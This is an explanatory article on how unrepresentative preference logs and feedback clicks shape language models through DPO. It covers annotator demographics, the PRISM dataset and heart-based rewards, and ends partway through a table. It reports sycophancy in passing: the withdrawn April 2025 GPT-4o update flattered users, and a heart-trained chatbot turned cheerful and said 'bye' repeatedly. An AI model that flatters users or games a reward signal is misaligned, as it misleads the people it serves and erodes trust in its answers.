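# Underrepresented users and distribution shift in offline preference learning

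## What are logged preference data, and how do models learn from them?

Preference learning is a late stage in the training of a language model. It begins after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of documents, and usually after developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Those stages do not teach the model which of two passable answers people would prefer, so developers show people a prompt with two answers and ask them to pick one. The stored choices form a log, and training on such a log without collecting new data is called offline preference learning.

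The people in the log are rarely a representative sample of those who will use the finished model. Statisticians call a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used a distribution shift. If elderly users, Hindi speakers, or people who never press a feedback button are scarce in the log, their preferences may have little influence on the model. Whether the model serves them worse as a result, and by how much, depends on the mathematics of training and on which part of the log differs from actual use.

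### From a click to a stored record

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give an example of preference data in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer proposes a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline, and the other begins "Just say you were busy". A labeller prefers the apology. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair, usually written with $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one.

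The label can come from a paid annotator or from a user. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows interfaces for both. In an early one from the AI company Anthropic, a labeller chats with the model and chooses between two candidate replies. ChatGPT has also shown ordinary users two completions side by side. Many interfaces record the strength of the preference, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Training often discards the strength. Lambert notes that Anthropic's eight-point ratings were reduced to a binary signal before training, so the model gets the same signal from a labeller who finds the second answer to the student slightly brusque as from one who finds it insulting.

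According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions, and receives the labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A contract of about half a million dollars counts as small.

The person who writes a prompt is often not the person who judges the replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Conversations from live traffic first pass through a privacy and safety filter. Software then removes near-duplicate prompts and adjusts the mix by region, language, purpose and several other dimensions. Finally, annotators read the conversation history and rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. A group can therefore write many of the prompts but be nearly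 absent among the annotators, and counting the languages or regions in the prompts will not reveal this.

Models learn from users' own clicks less directly, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer and doesn't make a pair by itself. Meta trained classifiers to predict such clicks and used two of the classifiers to help pick training examples. *Lean Finder* (2025), which describes a search tool for a library of formal mathematics, did turn clicks into pairs on a small scale. It combined users' votes on individual search results with choices between two search systems, some made by users and some by GPT-4o, to produce 1,154 triplets of a query, a chosen result and a rejected one.

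### From the record to an update

To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

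The left side is the probability that a person shown both answers to $x$ picks $y_1$. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into this probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer is picked half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 unit higher is picked about 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is 3 units higher about 95 per cent. With a 10-unit difference, the lower-reward answer is picked roughly once in 22,000 comparisons. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, since only differences matter. More important for what follows, $r$ does not depend on who is choosing, so the same reward function is used for everyone who contributed to the log.

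Given a reward, the model should earn as much of it as possible without drifting too far from where it started. The standard objective puts a price on the drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, treated as what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, normally the fine-tuned version. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far π has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$'s, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number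 β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can start to produce odd text on which the reward estimate is unreliable, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is low, even small differences in reward change the probabilities a lot. At β = 0.1, the value in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), one extra unit of reward for an answer multiplies its odds against another by about 22,000.

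Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from reading the solution backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward, which turns out to equal $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference, and the difference is all the Bradley-Terry formula needs. Substituting gives a loss that involves only the model and its reference:

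$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average now runs over the pairs in the log, and θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. ρ is the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as training raises the winning answer's probability relative to the losing answer's.

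For the student's question, the model and its reference are identical at the first step, so both logarithms are zero and σ(0) is one half. The update raises the probability of the polite apology and lowers that of the brusque reply, with a weight of β/2. As the gap between them grows, the weight shrinks, falling to about 0.05β once the expression inside σ reaches 3. If the model comes to rank the pair the wrong way round, the weight rises towards its maximum of β. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

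The calculation doesn't use the identity of the person who clicked. The full update averages the contributions of all pairs in the log, and at the start of training every pair has the same weight. A group that supplied a tenth of the pairs therefore supplies a tenth of the terms in that average, whatever its share of the eventual users.

### Reward models, reinforcement learning and the meaning of "offline"

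DPO replaced a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs using the same Bradley-Terry formula. The language model then writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers, so it takes less computation and is simpler to run.

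In theory, both methods have the same optimum, but Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which their results can differ. The reference model splits its probability between the first two of three possible answers and gives the third none. The log holds a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has probability zero, even if some of the freed probability goes to the third, which the log doesn't cover. Under the reinforcement-learning objective, the third answer stays at zero because the reference model gives it zero probability. Zeng and colleagues conclude that DPO is a poor choice when the log covers the possible answers badly.

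Whether training is offline depends on when the answers are generated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it by how often developers update the copy of the model that writes the training answers. They never update that copy in offline training, update it after every training step in online training, and update it less often in semi-online training. The researchers tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on user prompts in each way. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, the win rate rose from 27 per cent before training to 53 per cent with offline DPO and 83 per cent with online DPO. Offline reinforcement learning more broadly has the same restriction, since the learner gets a fixed log of answers and feedback and cannot try something new to see how people react.

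The gap in win rates is large, but we can learn little about representation from it, because the labels in that experiment came from an existing reward model and no person judged the fresh answers in any of the runs. The usual reinforcement-learning pipeline also scores new answers with a reward model trained on older human judgements. Moving from DPO to online training can therefore fix a shortage of relevant answers, but it doesn't add new people to the data unless someone collects their judgements.

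### Four ways a log can differ from deployment

**Who gives the feedback.** Each group $g$ has a log share $p_g$, the fraction of the log it supplies, and a population share $q_g$, the fraction of the intended users it makes up. Problems start when the two differ. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative labellers and almost entirely English data among the stated limitations of well-known human-feedback work. Swahili-speaking users of such a model are a group with $q_g$ above zero and $p_g$ near zero.

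A preference log can include the right users but miss many of the questions they ask. For example, a log of office workers drafting emails will contain few of the questions those same people ask at night about a sick child. Logged prompts also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a live test, training on the newer prompts raised usage per active user by 10.6 per cent relative to training on the older ones. The prompts included earlier turns of conversation, so part of the gain may reflect how the older models talked rather than what users wanted to discuss.

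People can only choose between the answers they are shown. The model or mixture of models that wrote those answers is called the logging policy, and it need not resemble the model being trained. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model whose DPO stage used answers written by other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected one, with no person comparing them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training another model on a preference dataset from the Olmo project.

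Coverage is how far a log contains the kinds of prompts and answers that the trained model will receive or produce. When coverage is poor, the answer a user wants may never be among the options. Meta's characters at one stage replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model was itself biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected extra preference pairs and curated new training examples, and the failure rate on a hard test set dropped from 75 to 1.5 per cent. They do not trace where the bias came from, but if both candidate replies are in English, a Hindi speaker's click cannot show a preference for Hindi.

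Users leave most conversations unrated, and those conversations differ from the rated ones. Nie and colleagues observed that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot character asks a clarifying question and give it later, to the concrete answer. A classifier trained on those clicks favoured wordy answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a chat, while exchanging thanks and good wishes, which rewarded flattery. Statisticians call feedback "missing not at random" when its absence depends on the satisfaction it is meant to measure.

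OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a better-known case. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI says that several changes may have contributed, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. The episode does not show how much of this was due to self-selection. People who click may like flattery more than those who don't, or everybody may like it in the moment.

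Logged preference data can fail an underrepresented group in three separate ways that can produce the same complaint. The log may contain too few of the group's members, it may contain too few answers they would want, and the members who choose to leave feedback may differ from those who don't. These faults can also interact. If members of a group rarely click, their share of the log falls below their share of users even when the feedback button is open to all. Importance weights, which make some records count more than others, are the obvious remedy for lopsided shares. But even a log that matches each group's share of users can lack every answer a group would have chosen, or contain feedback only from when its members were happiest.

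### Two groups and two answers

A small example keeps these faults apart. One prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the users fall into two groups. Members of group M prefer A by 1 unit of reward. Members of group N prefer B by 10:

$$r_M(A) - r_M(B) = 1, \qquad r_N(B) - r_N(A) = 10$$

For example, a question about a medicine might have two answers that give the same advice, with answer A brisk and technical and answer B in plain words. Readers in M find A slightly more pleasant, but readers in N, who learned English late or left school early, cannot safely act on it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a member of M picks A about 73 per cent of the time, while a member of N almost always picks B.

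90 per cent of the pairs in the log come from M and 10 per cent from N, so $p_M = 0.9$ and $p_N = 0.1$. The intended users are split evenly, so $q_M = q_N = 0.5$. Everyone in the log faces the same prompt, sees both answers and gives a label, so the log differs from the intended users only in its proportions of M and N.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar case, in which 90 per cent of the population mildly prefers one answer and the remaining 10 per cent finds that answer offensive. The minority's share of the data matches its share of the population, so its disadvantage comes entirely from how training combines preferences of different strength. The two-group example adds a sampling error, because N is a minority in the log but half of the audience. DPO trained on this log favours A, and the two causes need different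 remedies. Correcting the shares would count N's labels in proportion to N's share of the audience, but each label would still be a single bit that doesn't record whether the person cared by 1 unit or by 10.

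## Who supplies the feedback?

In the two-group example, members of M supply nine in ten preference pairs by assumption. In a real log, each group's share depends on how the developer collects the labels. Companies that pay for annotation choose the annotators, directly or through a vendor, while feedback from a live product comes from whichever users choose to give it. Until about 2022, some developers described their paid annotators in detail, but they have never published much about the users who give feedback in their products.

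### Paid annotators

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) contains one of the first descriptions of the people who supply feedback, based on an optional, anonymous survey of those who compared summaries for the project. They varied in age, nationality and schooling, but were "more likely to be White and American".

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives a fuller account of the people who supplied feedback for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a survey. Anthropic described its own crowd workers the same year, and *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) summarises what it disclosed. The consultancy Oxford Economics published the most recent survey in *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation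 Industry* (2025). It covers 914 people in the United States who work on Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform. Scale AI hosts the report and supplied some of its data.

| | InstructGPT labellers, 2022 | Anthropic crowd workers, 2022 | Outlier annotators, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Nationality: 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All in the US | All in the US, because the survey covered nobody else |
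| Age | 74% under 35, nobody over 64 | About 80% aged 45 or under | 65% under 45, 2% over 64 |
| Education | 89% with a bachelor's or master's degree | Over 70% with a bachelor's or master's degree | 84% with a bachelor's degree or more |
| Ethnicity | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White | 68% White | About two-thirds White |

The survey asked labellers about their ethnicity and nationality, not where they lived, although Chalkidis reads the 53 per cent in the first column as the share living in Southeast Asia. The sample was also very small, and the 22 per cent who were Filipino were probably four contractors.

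The two pools from 2022 differ so much in nationality and ethnicity that there is hardly a typical annotator. Education is more consistent across the pools. In the Outlier survey, the share with at least a bachelor's degree is twice the American workforce's 42 per cent. None of the InstructGPT respondents had left school without a diploma. If any of these pools had compared the answers to the medicine question from the two-group example, few of the annotators would have been early school leavers who needed the plain-language answer.

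Depending on how its members are recruited, a pool of contractors can match the population's demographics and still represent few of a group's distinctive preferences. OpenAI said that it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. It selected them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a loose cut-off of 75 per cent. It also asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, which should have broadened the pool, but the agreement test tends to narrow it. A candidate from group N who keeps preferring plain answers where the researchers prefer technical ones is likely to fail, and the members of N who pass will be those whose judgements resemble the researchers'.

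According to Chalkidis, Anthropic recruited from the more qualified workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, kept the most prolific, and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions, which told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data and reversed that order for the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore label the same pair differently in the two phases, even if their own preferences had not changed.

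### What developers disclosed after 2022

Chalkidis studied how disclosure has changed by searching the public documents of six model series, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, for answers to ten questions about how the companies set objectives and gather preference data. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given good information, and all three gave much less in later releases. From GPT-4 through GPT-5, OpenAI added nothing about who the labellers were or how it recruited them. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 but didn't report the number of annotators or any demographics. It described tests of grammar, reading and judgement on sensitive topics, though these may have applied only to people writing example answers. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, without saying whether these include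 preference data. Alibaba disclosed nothing about its annotators.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) write in *Position* that after 2022 developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting" annotators' backgrounds and training. They cite Chalkidis for this, so their paper is not independent confirmation. The claim fits all six series on demographics but is slightly too strong on training, given Meta's account of its tests.

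It also fits a recent document from one of the five companies, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. The document runs to more than 200 pages, but its section on crowd workers is a single paragraph. In that paragraph, Anthropic says it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and expects those platforms to pay fairly and keep workplaces safe. It doesn't say how many people do this work, where they live, how old they are or which languages they speak. For the other four companies, the audit's evidence ends in 2025.

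Commercial secrecy probably explains some of the silence. Another reason may be that people now supply less of the data. Meta said that most of Llama 3's training data came from models, and Chalkidis notes that the 2025 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic don't make clear whether human preference data was used at all. When a model picks the winning answer, a count of annotators by country no longer describes who shaped the log. That influence has moved to the people who wrote the judging model's instructions and those whose preferences shaped that model.

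The Outlier survey fills only a little of this gap. It doesn't cover annotators outside the United States, although Chalkidis cites several journalists' reports that companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries. It is also about annotation in general, so it doesn't show who ranked answers for any particular model.

### From using a product to pressing a button

A click reaches the log only if someone uses the product, notices the feedback button and decides to press it. Groups can differ at each of these steps, and the differences multiply. Let $m_g$ be the number of messages an average member of group $g$ receives from the model, $a_g$ the fraction of those messages that go to people who know about the button, and $c_g$ the chance that such a person reacts to a given message. The group's share of the clicks is then

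$$p_g = \frac{q_g\, m_g\, a_g\, c_g}{\sum_h q_h\, m_h\, a_h\, c_h}$$

where $q_g$ is its share of the users and the sum runs over all groups $h$. Suppose M and N each make up half of the users. If members of M get twice as many messages, are one and a half times as likely to know about the button, and are three times as likely to press it, M supplies nine clicks for every one from N. That reproduces the 90–10 split of the two-group example, though the button was open to everyone on the same terms.

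*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that the feedback behind ChatGPT became much more diverse once users in 193 countries could give it. But the number of countries shows only where users can give feedback. It would include a country with many users but hardly any feedback.

The best public evidence on the later steps comes from *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), which reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. The researchers recruited them through social media, technical forums and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. About 84 per cent had given feedback through the interface, but this figure can't be generalised to all users, because the researchers were looking for people who give feedback and screened the Prolific participants accordingly. The answers from the 78 respondents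 who had not used any of the feedback features are more informative. Their most common reason, given by 35 per cent, was that they didn't know the option existed.

Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. The types of feedback were mostly spread evenly across demographic groups, although written comments were linked to region. Most respondents reported no barriers to using ChatGPT or leaving feedback, and those who did mostly named language and internet connection. Because the Prolific participants had to be fluent in English, the survey could not measure language barriers well. Over three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63 per cent were men. Cooper and Zafiroglu say that the sample represents neither ChatGPT users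 nor the subset who give feedback, and the interface has changed since.

### What hearts reward

Meta has published the most detailed account of training on users' clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the Meta AI chatbot, where users can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. About 0.1 per cent of the model's messages received one. Hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a chat warmly.

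The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated most closely with users returning. Users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and people who already like the product may both react positively to more messages and return more often.

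The team then trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. A random million would have contained about a thousand hearts, so they raised the number to 100,000, or 10 per cent. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it, liked it but didn't react, or had never discovered the feature.

Raising the proportion of hearts makes the classifier easier to train, but it doesn't make the people who gave them more representative. If the hearted and unhearted examples are each a random sample of their kind, the change adds the same constant, about 4.7, to the log-odds of a heart for every message. The classifier's ranking of answers should therefore stay the same, and so should each group's share of the hearts.

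The classifier predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then used it as a reward to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

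| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise is from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, which the researchers calculate is well outside the range of chance. The smaller gain is less certain, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 extra hearts per 100,000. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user sends many.

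The model became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the strongest heart reward sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had typed something unclear, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart in the training data. The safety score also fell, though the classifier sometimes marked down justified refusals. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, roughly where they had already been most common.

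Here, whether someone gives feedback depends on the moment as well as the person. Someone might send a heart after a comforting chat at night and nothing after a correct answer about tax the next morning. Even if every group of users sent hearts at the same rate, the log would overrepresent the kinds of conversation that prompt them. Han and colleagues break down the results by type of conversation but not by type of user, so we can't tell whether any group fared worse.

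### The flattering update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a similar signal can pass testing. The update combined a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, with favourable results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update based on the users' reactions. It began the rollout on 24 April and started a full rollback four days later.

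The live trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied partly on the same signal used in training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will get more of them. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such behaviour even when trial results look good.

The episode is evidence of what this kind of feedback rewards. OpenAI published no breakdown of the clicks by age, country or any other user characteristic, so the episode is not evidence of a demographic effect.

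### Feedback in users' replies

People also react to an answer in their next message by rephrasing the question, pointing out a mistake, asking for something missing or saying thanks. Researchers call this implicit feedback, and developers can collect it without a feedback button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for it in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a website where visitors compare anonymous models.

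The researchers hand-labelled the user's turns in just over a hundred conversations. More than half of the later user messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative and praise was rare, whereas a log of heart reactions records mostly praise. This kind of feedback comes disproportionately from people who continue the conversation. Users who leave after the first answer, whether because it was useless or because it was exactly what they wanted, provide no reply to analyse.

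Praise was hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find more examples, and compared the prompts that led to praise with random ones. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average in both collections. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests and, in the LMSYS logs, encouraging it to break its own rules. But in WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were also the best written. The automatic labels were often wrong. On fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini told praise, complaint and no feedback apart only 55 per cent of the time, so small differences between the groups of prompts deserve little weight.

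Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used the content of complaints to improve a model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the complaints are useful and the usual evaluation is at fault. They had models revise answers from real English conversations with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it, and a small model in 53 per cent with it and 26 per cent without. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a judging model preferred that revision just 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. Another model decided whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

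Before the experiment, they asked a model to keep only complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it kept 47.9 per cent. Their example of a complaint to discard comes from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. The filter makes sense for general training, but it could also remove complaints that distinguish an underrepresented group. It might discard "Please say that in simpler words" as a personal wish, even if half of the intended users would say the same.

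### Comparing the log with the users

To know whether a group is underrepresented, we need both its log share and its population share. For feedback buttons, we don't have the log share. Cooper and Zafiroglu found no public figures on how many ChatGPT users leave feedback or what kind of people they are, and neither Meta's paper on hearts nor OpenAI's account of the April update includes any. Without public demographic data on the people whose clicks trained these models, a claim that the clicks come mainly from young men, or mainly from Americans, is currently a guess.

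The share of people who use chatbots also changes quickly. Two surveys that Cooper and Zafiroglu cite found that 14 and 16 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT by spring 2023, and a third survey found 23 per cent in early 2024. The InstructGPT labellers answered their questionnaire before ChatGPT was released, so their ages and nationalities are weak evidence of how well today's annotators match today's users. Early adopters of a technology tend to be better educated than later ones. If annotators remain as highly educated as the Outlier survey suggests, the gap in education between them and users has probably grown.

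Underrepresentation would be easier to correct in paid annotation, because the developer decides whom to hire. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend that developers define the target population, set quotas for its subgroups, recruit through several channels and record each annotator's background. A few research datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment, keep such records. Without them, a developer cannot give a group's labels more weight, because it doesn't know which labels came from that group.

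## Do different groups judge answers differently?

An unbalanced pool of annotators distorts a log only if its groups prefer different answers. For one prompt with two answers, let $s_g$ be the fraction of group $g$ that picks answer A. With two groups, the share of labels favouring A in the log exceeds the share among the intended users by

$$(p_M - q_M)\,(s_M - s_N)$$

In the medicine example, M's share of the log is 40 percentage points too high, and 73 per cent of M but almost nobody in N picks A. Multiplying the excess share by the difference between the groups gives 29 points, which is how much the log overstates support for A. A gets 66 per cent of the labels in the log but would get 37 per cent from a fair sample of users, so the imbalance changes the winner. If the groups' rates of picking A differed by only 5 points, the same imbalance would move the result by 2 points.

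To measure the gaps between real groups, researchers need ratings linked to the people who gave them. The PRISM dataset provides such ratings.

### What PRISM found

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. In late 2023, participants completed a survey about themselves and then had six conversations each: two about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. In each conversation, they wrote an opening prompt, received replies from up to four models, and scored each reply on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't show the number. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good reply.

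All the participants came from Prolific. Two samples of 300, one British and one American, roughly matched the national census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the team ran 33 country studies with quotas, so that countries with many active Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. People like group N in the medicine example are therefore probably scarce even in a dataset designed for diversity.

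Groups differed somewhat in what they asked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Of the estimated links between identity and topic, 11 per cent were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. But the groups' topics overlapped a lot, and most small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People also disagreed about replies to the same question, so differences in topic don't explain all the differences in ratings.

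The ranking of the models changed with the raters' region. Mistral-7b rose seven places among African participants, and Llama-7b fell seven among Asian participants. Some of this may be chance, because the rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, and the regions outside the two census samples had only about 900 participants in total.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether it matters who gives the feedback. They drew groups of participants, took the model each group rated highest, and measured how well it suited other people. Groups made up only of men, or only of White people, tended to choose models that suited people outside the group less well. In one comparison, 100 White participants seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100, but their choice left non-White people worse off. An average over all users can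 therefore hide a minority's loss. The most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when they saw it with up to three others, so even a perfectly representative group would not have chosen a model that pleased everyone.

This experiment uses feedback only to choose among finished models, which is much cruder than training on that feedback. But it shows that the composition of the pool can change who benefits.

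### How much do demographics explain?

The main text of the PRISM paper gives no figure for the share of variation in ratings that demographics explain. It does report that features of the replies, such as length, formatting and refusals, explained 6 per cent of the variation.

Later work on the same data suggests that the demographic share is small. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to predict which replies PRISM participants would choose. Personal information, which included people's stated priorities as well as demographics, improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11. The researchers found stable differences between individuals, especially in how much they favored longer replies, but a typical participant's six conversations were too few to measure these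 differences well. The limited data may therefore explain some of the missing predictive power.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back after two years, and 530 took part in a blind comparison of models. A model tuned with DPO on everyone's pooled ratings did almost as well as one that had also learned each person's own preferences. The researchers also tried describing the user in a model's instructions. A description based on age, gender and employment worked about as well as a richer one that included a summary of the person's past preferences, and both did worse than tuning.

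*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports similarly weak results for predicting annotators' labels. Including the annotator's gender in a Llama model's prompt raised its agreement with the human labels from 0.347 to 0.350, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Including all the demographic attributes at once made every model's predictions worse. This is only indirect evidence about people, since groups may differ in ways that a model fails to predict.

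A characteristic that barely helps to predict one person's choice can still bias a log. If 59 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another prefer answer A, knowing someone's group hardly improves a guess about that person. But if the groups' shares of the log differ from their shares of users by 40 points, the proportion of labels favouring A will be off by almost 4 points, however large the log grows. An error of that size changes which answer wins only when users are almost evenly split.

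### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the premise most directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, again through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

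All the prompts were about gender, and many were provocative. One asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a model without safety filtering, and the researchers sometimes told it to write as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy. Because everyone had the same topic, differences in ratings could not come from differences in topic.

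The researchers estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. They then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of contrasting groups, using equal numbers of ratings from each, and repeated this for seven base models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table also shows how much the members of each group agreed about toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

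| Groups compared | Difference in ratings | Difference between the tuned models | Alpha within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | Women's model less toxic by 0.035 | 0.38 and 0.38 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | Liberals' model more emotionally aware by 0.049 | 0.33 and 0.39 |
| Black and White participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | White participants' model more emotionally aware by 0.046 | 0.44 and 0.35 |

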